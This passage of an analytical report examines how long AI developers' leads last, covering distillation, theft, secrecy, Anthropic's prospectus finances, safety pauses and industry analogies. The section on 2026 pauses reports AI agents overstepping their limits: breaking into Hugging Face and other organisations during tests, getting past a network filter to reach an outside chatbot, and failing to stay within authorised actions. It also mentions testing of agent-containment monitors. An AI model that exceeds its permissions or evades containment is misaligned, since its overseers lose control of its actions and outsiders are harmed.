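Whitfill is right that a leader who sells access to its best model also sells research labour. But the rival does not receive the model's parameters, so it has to start from a weaker model of its own or train a new one, using its own data and chips. Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff have been using GPT-8 since before its release and may already have begun work on its successor. To overtake OpenAI, the rival would need some further advantage, such as more compute or better ideas about what the rented model should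 do.

Renting the leader's model mainly removes a rival's delay in automating. Under the lead formula, a developer that starts four months ahead and works 1.7 times as fast keeps its four-month lead if the rival gets the model four months late, but the lead falls to 2.4 months if the rival gets it immediately. Anthropic says Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own AI research, but it does not say by how much.

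A leader could forbid customers from using its model to build competing models. The ban is hard to enforce, because a request to fix code for training a model looks much the same whether it comes from a competitor or a hospital. If the leader instead trains its model to refuse such requests, it loses customers who build their own small AI systems and pose no threat.

A leading developer can also keep its best model in-house and sell a weaker or narrower one. Or it can restrict access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Limits on each customer's usage also hold back a rival whose research requires running very many copies of the model.

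Each of these defences costs money. A model kept in-house earns nothing from customers, though it still occupies chips and its training may have been the company's largest expense. The developer also learns less about the model's faults. Withholding a model works only if no competitor sells one nearly as good. When OpenAI and Google have equally good models, a follower that cannot rent from one can rent from the other, and the company that withheld its model loses sales without holding the follower back. A developer has the most reason to withhold a model when it is well ahead, which is also when selling access would bring in the most money.

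### Distillation

A follower can also use the leader's model as a teacher. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones, and adjusts the parameters *θ* of its own model, the student, to increase

Σ log *P*<sub>θ</sub>(answer | question),

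where *P*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. This is the same prediction exercise as in pre-training, but the text comes from a better model and covers exactly the tasks the follower wants to improve. The teacher can also score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which saves the follower from building a checker for work that no simple program can mark.

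Buying a leading model's answers is cheap compared with research. At $15 per million tokens (a token is typically a short word or part of one), a follower would pay $150,000 for ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each. If it spread the questions over 5,000 accounts, each account would send 2,000, as many as a busy programmer's coding agent could send in ordinary work.

Developers often legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Its paper cites a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who said that distillation lets Chinese developers avoid investing in their own data pipelines. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also condemned unauthorised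 distillation.

These accusers all compete with the accused or represent companies that do. Nobody has shown publicly how many months distillation saves. Anthropic says the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and evasion of its export controls on chips, but gives no calculation separating the effect of each measure.

Distillation teaches a student model little about tasks that its developer never asked the teacher about, and the teacher's answers alone do not reveal how the leader trained it. A follower also cannot start distilling a model until it has access to it. If it gets access on the day of release, then spends one month collecting answers and two months on training and tests, it will be at least three months behind the release, and further behind the model's completion. Distillation can therefore keep a follower close, but cannot put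 it ahead by itself. Anthropic says that a developer also needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

To prevent rivals from training on its model's outputs, a leader can check customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which makes especially good training material. These measures also burden honest customers, who have to prove who they are, may lose access when a detector makes a mistake, and cannot inspect the reasoning when an answer is wrong. Anthropic also wants American developers to share information about such attacks and Congress to state clearly that they are illegal, which suggests that existing law does not settle whether they are.

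### Papers, staff and secrecy

A follower that learns how the leader built its model does not need the model itself. Papers spread methods most widely. Open-source versions of AlphaEvolve, for example, appeared within months of the original. Even a vague announcement helps, because a follower that knows an approach works can put more compute into it and stop testing alternatives. When DeepSeek produced R1, OpenAI had explained o1-preview only in outline, but it had shown that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner.

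People who change employers bring unpublished know-how, such as which published methods fail at scale and which settings to try first. This could save a rival months on one part of development, but rarely on all of it, since few employees know the whole process. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. To keep know-how from leaving, a leading company can offer higher pay and shares that employees lose if they leave early, or tell each team only what it needs to know. Restricting information this way slows the company's own research, because teams may repeat work that others have already tried.

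Automation could reduce or increase how much rivals learn by hiring a lab's researchers. If AI agents run most of the experiments, a departing researcher will know fewer of the details. But someone who remembers only the main idea can ask the new employer's agents to work out the rest.

Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show how closely a leading developer guards such know-how. According to METR, the company described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some are hard to describe without revealing what was removed. According to thezvi, METR's interviews also left out especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR itself.

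This is good evidence that Anthropic regards its methods as a competitive asset, though it doesn't show how many months they would save a rival. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also gave a reason other than competition, arguing in the statement quoted by ETV Bharat that helping others go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so we can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

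Secrecy also leaves investors and legislators to judge the size of Anthropic's advantage without most of the evidence for it. McCandlish accepted that the secrecy makes METR's work harder to check. The American news site KSL reports that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

Information can also leak through an outside evaluator. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information known only to a small group within METR. The rules are mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems, but they also limit how much a disloyal employee could reveal.

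### Theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters, usually called its weights, can do more with the model than a customer who rents it. The thief can run as many copies as their chips allow, remove the safeguards, train the model further and use it for AI research, all without the developer seeing. The developer's lead over the thief shrinks to whatever progress the developer has made since finishing the stolen model. If the developer has a newer model three months later, the thief is three months behind again, but can now progress faster than before the theft.

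The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer can slow copying by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabytes a second, a terabyte takes about 28 hours to get out, and at 100 kilobytes a second, about 116 days. The limit must still leave room for the model's answers to customers, so it is easier to set low for a model that only employees use. But those employees need to load, modify and test the model, and obstacles to theft also slow that work.

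Stolen methods bring a slower benefit that may last longer. A rival still has to do the training, but can use the methods in several generations of models.

Attackers have targeted evaluators as well as developers. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. In March of that year, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The test was about misbehaving agents, not spies, but an outsider who took control of an agent with access to code and training data could use it to leak them.

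### Rediscovery at falling cost

If a leader prevented all copying, followers would still make many of the same discoveries themselves. They also need less compute than the leader did, because algorithms and chips improve in the meantime. In Epoch AI's table, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier, with about one-eighth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with about one-eighty-sixth of the compute, although Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative.

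These comparisons count only the compute used to train the model, not earlier failed experiments. They also cannot distinguish rediscovery from distillation. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and relies entirely on better algorithms to make up the difference. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the follower needs about 25 months to match what the leader can do now. If it falls tenfold a year, the top of the range they list, the follower needs 12 months. Yet Transformer put China seven months behind with about a tenth of America's compute. Chinese developers may concentrate their chips on fewer models, or benchmarks may overstate their models' abilities, but the short lag also suggests that they gain a lot from the leaders through the other channels.

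A leader that closed those channels could therefore expect a longer lead than it has today, but it would still lose any particular advantage in a year or two. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Secrecy can slow this process by hiding which approaches work, but it does not stop it. The leader can stay ahead only by making further discoveries, and it has to pay the full cost of finding them first.

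## What a lead is worth to a company

A company with the best AI model can use it to pay for the next one. The model brings in customers, their payments attract investors, and the company spends the money on compute to develop a better model. Rivals do the same, so the leader pulls further ahead only if it gains more from this cycle than they do.

Outsiders can now test the idea on one company, Anthropic, using its published accounts. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October, and an amended version with third-quarter results on 2 November. US rules require an auditor to check the annual figures in such a filing, but not those for part of a year. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts and, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, plans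 to delay its listing until 2027.

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) give the main figures from Anthropic's amended filing. The table's figure for OpenAI's funding comes from Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO at $965 billion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's revenue is the least certain entry, because Axios based *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) on unnamed sources.

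| Company | Figure | Amount | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Required |
| Anthropic | Revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Not required |
| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Not required |
| Anthropic | Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.57 billion | Not required |
| Anthropic | Share offering, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Not an accounting figure |
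| OpenAI | Funding round, March 2026 | $122 billion | None; press report |
| OpenAI | Revenue at an annual rate, September 2026 | about $70 billion | None; unnamed sources |

### From a better model to revenue

Anthropic's customers move to new models quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that stopped releasing better models would therefore soon have only older models to sell, and few customers choose those.

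Quarterly revenue gives some idea of what happens when a developer loses ground. Anthropic's rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Data retention rules may also have discouraged customers from using one model, and some people attribute the slowdown to the season.

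Even so, Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in that quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the one before. This suggests that going a few months without a clearly better model reduced its new business somewhat and lost it little existing business. Financial Express puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, which means that customers of a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Much of that growth probably reflects demand for AI in general, which would also have benefited a developer in second place.

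### From revenue to compute

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). That is 59 cents for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic uses much of this compute to answer customers' requests, so much less than 59 cents of each dollar goes to compute for research.

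Investors supply the rest, though Anthropic has spent little of their money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The capital has mattered more as backing for long contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute, and The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) reports that $447.5 billion of that is due before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, while annualized third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion.

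A company that can commit to ten years of payments also gets more compute for its money than one that has to rent by the month. Asianet Newsable reports that $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at a much higher price, was a main cause of Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter.

The share offering in November made capital even cheaper. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts the company's value at around $2 trillion after the first day's trading. At that price, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by issuing new shares worth one per cent of the company. Investors are paying for growth they expect, so the price would probably fall if they began to think a rival would win.

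The evidence so far supports the loop, but rivals can also raise capital. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models through its subsidiary SpaceXAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June. These sums set the three companies apart from small laboratories much more clearly than from one another.

Part of the leader's revenue also goes to its competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. Once all the capacity is available, SpaceXAI will receive about $3.1 billion a month, which it can spend on its own models. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains whether customers choose Claude or Gemini.

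By thezvi's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Companies have to list in a prospectus whatever could hurt the business, so the warning about rivals is partly a legal precaution, but Anthropic is still clearly stating that it expects others to automate AI research too.

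### Cheap models close behind

A lead earns money only while customers will pay extra for the better model, and prices are falling fast. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data in which the price of processing text with AI fell 97 per cent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Part of that drop may be due to customers choosing smaller models, so the price of a fixed capability may have fallen by a different amount. But developers have also cut the prices of leading models. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

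Developers on the platform Vercel have been moving to open-weight models, which handled 13 per cent of its text traffic in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. That left at most about a third for open-weight models, so customers must have paid at least roughly twice as much per unit of text for Claude as for those models. People apparently send routine work to cheap models and pay more for difficult work. One platform may not be typical, but the pattern fits both the falling prices and Anthropic's growing revenue.

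As cheap models improve, they can take over more of the difficult work, and the leader needs new tasks that only its model can do. Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan argues that total spending on AI would not shrink even after a 90 per cent price cut if usage keeps growing at its current pace. This is reassuring for the industry, but less so for a company that signed compute contracts on the assumption that it would keep its share of the spending.

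Anthropic also depends on a few large buyers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two companies, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of its revenue. SpaceX could switch to its own models.

Customers who build their daily work around a developer's products find switching harder. Among customers who spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the year, more than half used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025. If this continues, customers the company gains during a temporary lead in model quality could stay after the lead has gone.

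### Selling the model or using it

A developer with the best model has to decide how much access to sell. Sales pay for compute, but they also let rivals use the model for research and to train their own models. Training on its outputs, known as distillation, brings in revenue even when competitors do it. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic has been working to limit distillation and that its amended filing does not disclose how much income comes from it. Investors would like to know that figure because a buyer who mainly wants to copy the model may leave once the copy is good enough.

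Keeping the model for internal research avoids this problem, but chips that run research agents cannot serve customers at the same time. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute, including compute for research, so each dollar of compute used to serve customers earned at least $1.70 on average. If customers are waiting for capacity, moving $1 billion of compute a quarter from sales to research would cost the company at least $6.8 billion of revenue a year. It would lose almost no revenue by using chips that would otherwise sit idle overnight.

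The return on this investment is much harder to estimate. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that a laboratory's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year with human-led research. Automated researchers might raise that to 4.8 or eight times. After a year, a model of a given quality would then need 17 or 50 per cent less compute, respectively, than it would have otherwise. If the smaller saving applied to everything Anthropic runs, it would be worth nearly $7 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of spending.

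That roughly equals the revenue lost in the example, but nobody outside the company knows whether $1 billion of compute a quarter would produce such a gain. The saving also takes time to arrive and is an advantage only until competitors find the same improvements. Managers also have to decide which research directions get the compute. Hyperdimensional calls this bureaucratic politics and expects it to be much harder to automate than coding.

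Anthropic also limits its internal use of Claude for safety reasons. It says in its amended filing that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and create new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A rival willing to do without that oversight could go faster if its models were good enough.

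### Spending the lead on caution

A company with a four-month lead can also use it to slow down. In principle, it can spend up to four months testing a model, strengthening its safeguards or studying why it behaves as it does, and still release it before a rival has one as good. In a September essay that Moran quotes, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their models safer.

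No company has a lead of that length. Measured leads over open-weight developers are three to seven months, and the leading American developer has typically been overtaken within weeks. One developer acting alone could therefore gain only a fraction of the time Amodei wants. He addressed the whole industry for that reason, and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its progress on its own.

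Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

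*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", since one company pausing while the others rush ahead would not make the world safer. The argument is reasonable if the others are less careful and would take the leader's place. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is now committed to safety only when it leads, and could change its mind even then. It also finds no mechanism in the policy that would stop an unsafe release. Leads are now so short that the condition for pausing may rarely apply.

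The pauses in 2026 followed security incidents and had little to do with anyone's lead. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

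On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company stopped the run and promised to pause other training and tool use with its most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

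These decisions are good evidence that companies can pause despite competition. OpenAI gave up a planned product just after Anthropic had released a strong one in the same market. According to thezvi, Claude Opus 5.5 was then clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. But the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and those of known length lasted weeks. They also did not stop Anthropic's acceleration, which, as KSL points out, METR was measuring when Amodei called for a slowdown.

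Amodei made a stronger promise on the day Anthropic listed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to overrule him, because the co-founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board. So the company could displease its investors for a while, though it would still have to pay for its compute.

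### Why companies drop checks they would all like to keep

Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures may let less cautious competitors improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. A simple model shows why two companies might both give up such measures even though both would be better off keeping them.

Suppose a company can drop a safety check to release its model sooner and take profit *g* from its rival. Dropping the check also adds a probability *q* of a serious accident, which would cost each company *A* because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. The company gains by dropping the check if *g* is greater than *qA*. If both drop it, neither takes profit from the other, and each has an expected loss of 2*qA*.

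With *g* = $5 billion, *q* = 5 per cent and *A* = $60 billion, a company that drops the check is $2 billion better off, whether or not its rival does the same. But if both drop it, each is $6 billion worse off than if both had kept it. With more companies, the loss to each is larger, because each bears the risk from all the others.

The usual reply is that an accident hurts the company responsible more than its competitors. It may have to stop training, withdraw a product or deal with regulators while its competitors carry on. If this adds a loss *B*, dropping the check pays only when *g* is greater than *q*(*A* + *B*). If *B* is also $60 billion, the expected loss is $6 billion, which is more than the $5 billion gain, so a self-interested company keeps the check. OpenAI's experience over the summer supports this reply, because it lost training time and a release to its accidents.

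Automated research could make *B* larger. Models that help build their successors may pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", in Anthropic's words, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer that discovers such a flaw three generations late might have to retrain all three models, and lose more time than the original check would have taken. But because these flaws are hard to detect, a developer can easily leave them out of the calculation when a competitor is about to release.

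The reply is weakest for the worst accidents. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. Even careful companies would suffer for another developer's mistake. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic says the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own calculation of profit and loss leaves out any harm to the public beyond that amount.

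An agreement to keep the checks would remove the temptation if each side could tell whether the other was complying. In June, Anthropic proposed something like this, which To Vima describes as a global agreement on how to slow development, with a way of verifying that competitors respect it. Inspectors would have to examine research inside the companies, since a developer could stop releasing models but keep improving them in private. They would also need to measure the pace of that research, which is difficult even for the developer. According to UA.News, Anthropic admits in its amended filing that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and may miss one in future.

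## How long leads lasted in industry

Measurements of one AI developer's lead over another go back only a few years. Economists have studied imitation in other industries for much longer, measuring how soon rivals learn of a new technology, how soon they sell something similar, and how long the first company keeps its customers and profits.

### How soon rivals find out

In the 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American manufacturers that did a lot of research. Mansfield (1985) found that rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year of its introduction, they knew in detail how it worked.

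These averages are rough. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) uses a 2014 survey of Belgian companies with similar questions. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether a competitor had found out about their research or copied the result, but they struggled to say how long it had taken.

Automated AI research is a process that customers never see, so it should be easier to hide than a product that a rival can buy and take apart. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) says that processes do leak more slowly than products, but that in Mansfield's data their details also came out within about a year. It also cites Lieberman's research on 39 chemical industries, where production methods spread widely enough for latecomers to enter, even though producers' costs fell strongly with experience.

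Rivals take longer to build on an idea than to hear about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traces ideas through citations and puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. AI developers work much faster. Open-source versions of AlphaEvolve appeared within months.

### What copying costs

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner had earlier studied the cost and time of imitation, in a 1981 study that Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They gathered data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated how much copying would cost and how long it would take.

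On average, an imitator spent 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took 70 per cent as long, counting from the start of applied research to the product's launch. But for about half the products, the imitator's costs were either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent of the innovator's.

The innovator's lead depends mostly on when the imitator starts. Suppose a product takes three years to develop and a rival needs 70 per cent as long, or about 25 months. If the rival hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once, it launches about four months after the innovator. If it waits until a year after the launch, when it knows how the product works, the innovator's lead is just over three years. AI developers are closer to the first case, since they all know that their rivals are automating research. OpenAI has published a target date for its automated researcher.

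Copying cost at least as much as inventing for about one product in seven. In these cases, the innovator often had know-how that its rivals lacked, built up through long experience with related products. Such know-how does not appear in patents and is hard for outsiders to obtain. An AI developer's records of failed training runs are a similar asset.

Patents gave less protection than people tend to assume. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented innovations within four years. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 per cent, but about 30 per cent for drugs. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose secret information.

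Competitors also began to enter new markets faster over the last century. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time from the first commercial sale to the entry of later competitors for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. A lead can outlast a competitor's arrival, because the competitor's first product may be worse or more expensive.

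### How long pioneers stay in front

Studies from the 1980s seemed to show that pioneers kept about 30 per cent of their market for a long time. Most of these studies used PIMS, a database of surviving businesses, in which 52 per cent of firms described themselves as pioneers. The database left out pioneers that had failed, and successful latecomers could wrongly remember being first.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, identified the first company to sell the product in each of 36 categories, from cameras to personal computers. They relied on 450 articles and 125 books, using accounts written while each market was forming. They found that 47 per cent of these pioneers had failed and only 11 per cent still led their market. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent, or 19 per cent among survivors. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer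 typically led for five years.

The sample favoured pioneers, because some categories came from a list of long-lived brands and others from a set of famous pioneers. But the results depend on how one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Market share is also a poor measure of profit, and a pioneer that failed after ten years may have earned its investors a good return.

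The evidence on profits is mixed. Lieberman and Montgomery report that Boulding and Christen's 2003 analysis found pioneers more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. That analysis used PIMS, so it too left out the pioneers that failed. Lieberman and Montgomery also cite a 2005 study of 4,480 firms in China, which found that pioneers had a small advantage in market share but found little evidence that they were more profitable. A study of 96 foreign-invested firms in China found that early entrants earned higher returns on sales.

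The most successful companies in Golder and Tellis's sample were those that led when sales began to grow quickly. On average they entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in the post-war categories. Only 8 per cent of them failed, and 53 per cent still led their market. Remington Rand sold the first mainframe computer in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. Golder and Tellis attribute these companies' success to their willingness to commit large resources early in a market's growth. If AI follows this pattern, being the first to automate research matters less than being the first to do it on a very large scale.

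### When being first pays

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, proposed three sources of lasting advantage. A pioneer may stay ahead technically through experience or patents, buy up scarce assets before others want them, or have customers who find it costly to switch to another supplier. They later added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

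An AI developer gains experience from every training run, though some of what it learns leaks. It can reserve chips and electricity years ahead, but its main rivals have signed similar contracts. Customers who build their work around one developer's tools are slower to leave. Network effects are weaker than in social media, because a programmer gains little when others use the same coding model.

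Rapid technical change works against pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) describes research by Suarez and Lanzolla, who found that pioneers do better in markets that evolve slowly. A later study of European mobile-phone companies found that pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

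*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* compares 36 product categories and finds that pioneers do better where buyers value variety and worse where they value quality. Pioneers also have smaller market shares and fail more often in categories where later entrants benefit from newer technology. AI models improve quickly, and their customers mostly want the best quality for the price, so a developer can't expect one early success to keep it ahead.

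Automation might still help a developer to be first repeatedly. The studies of pioneers cover companies that entered a market once, with a new product, but a better research process could give its owner a head start with every new generation of models. In memory chips, some companies lost their lead with each new generation, while one kept its lead for decades.

### Memory chips

Makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, move to a new generation of chip every few years. At first, a large share of the chips on each silicon wafer are faulty. Engineers find the causes one by one, so the cost per chip falls as a company makes more chips.

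Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much production experience lowered chipmakers' costs, using quarterly data on firms' production across seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20 per cent each time experience doubled. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. But the other firms together made far more chips, so much of what a typical firm learned came from its competitors.

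Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips of one generation. The leader made 40 million of them and a follower made 10 million. If a firm learns a third as much from another firm's chip as from one of its own, the leader has the equivalent of 60 million chips' experience and the follower has 40 million. The leader's costs are then about 12 per cent lower than the follower's. Without spillovers they would be 36 per cent lower, because the leader has made four times as many chips. Irwin and Klenow found that knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them.

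They also found that experience with one generation usually did little to reduce costs in the next. Each new generation therefore gave followers another chance. Samsung nevertheless became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and remained the largest for more than three decades. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that Samsung entered each generation first, charged high prices while it had few competitors, and used the profits to be first in the next. It needed a lot of outside money to start this cycle. According to the market research firm Counterpoint, the South Korean company SK Hynix overtook Samsung in DRAM revenue in early 2025 because of its strength in the fast memory used with AI chips.

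Anthropic and OpenAI are attempting a similar cycle to Samsung's, using the income from one model to pay for the next. As in memory chips, some of what an AI developer learns stays within the company and some spreads to others. However, memory makers learned by producing millions of identical chips, whereas AI developers learn from experiments. A DRAM follower had to build an expensive factory before it could learn much from its own production, while an AI follower can rent chips and use a competitor's model within a day. Knowledge therefore probably spreads faster between AI developers than Irwin and Klenow estimated for memory makers.

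### Chip-design software

Engineers drew the first microprocessors largely by hand. Intel's 4004, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, while a leading AI chip today has more than 100 billion. Engineers now describe in code what a chip should do, and separate programs translate the description into logic circuits, place and connect the parts, and check for mistakes. These programs run on chips that earlier versions helped to design, so the industry's tools have been helping to improve their own hardware for about half a century.

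In the 1970s, large companies such as IBM wrote their own chip design software, and smaller chip makers could not buy anything as good. In the 1980s, independent vendors began selling such tools to everyone. Synopsys, for example, was founded by engineers from General Electric who had worked on translating descriptions of chips into circuits. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens now supply most of the market.

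The design-software vendors kept only a small part of the gain. In 2024 they took in about $19 billion, including licences for ready-made circuit designs, which was 3 per cent of the roughly $630 billion in sales made by the world's chip companies. Much of the benefit went to chip makers' customers, who got far more computing power for their money, and to companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which could design advanced chips without writing their own tools or building a factory. Companies with good in-house design software lost most of the advantage it had given them, and competition shifted to the chips' design and manufacture.

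The sale of chip-design software by Synopsys and Cadence is the closest precedent for a developer that sells a model capable of AI research. If several vendors sell equally good automated researchers, every developer can buy one, and none gains much advantage over the others. Synopsys and Cadence do not sell processors in competition with Nvidia, so they have no competitive reason to withhold their best tools from it. An AI developer, however, competes with some of its customers, so it may keep its best model for itself.

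The loop also never led to runaway progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but this took more and more human work even as tools improved. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up the pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Design software automated part of the work while people still made the main decisions, much like partial automation in AI. This case provides less evidence about full automation, because no design program could replace the researchers.

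### High-speed trading

A speed advantage can be worth a lot to one company while adding little to the industry's total profits. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied an extreme example in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Futures on the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, and a fund that follows the same index trades in New York. The two prices should move together, but when one moves first, the fastest trader can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one.

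In 2010 Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13, and traders who wanted to compete had to pay to use it. Within about two years, microwave links had cut the time to around 9 milliseconds, and traders who relied on the cable were too slow.

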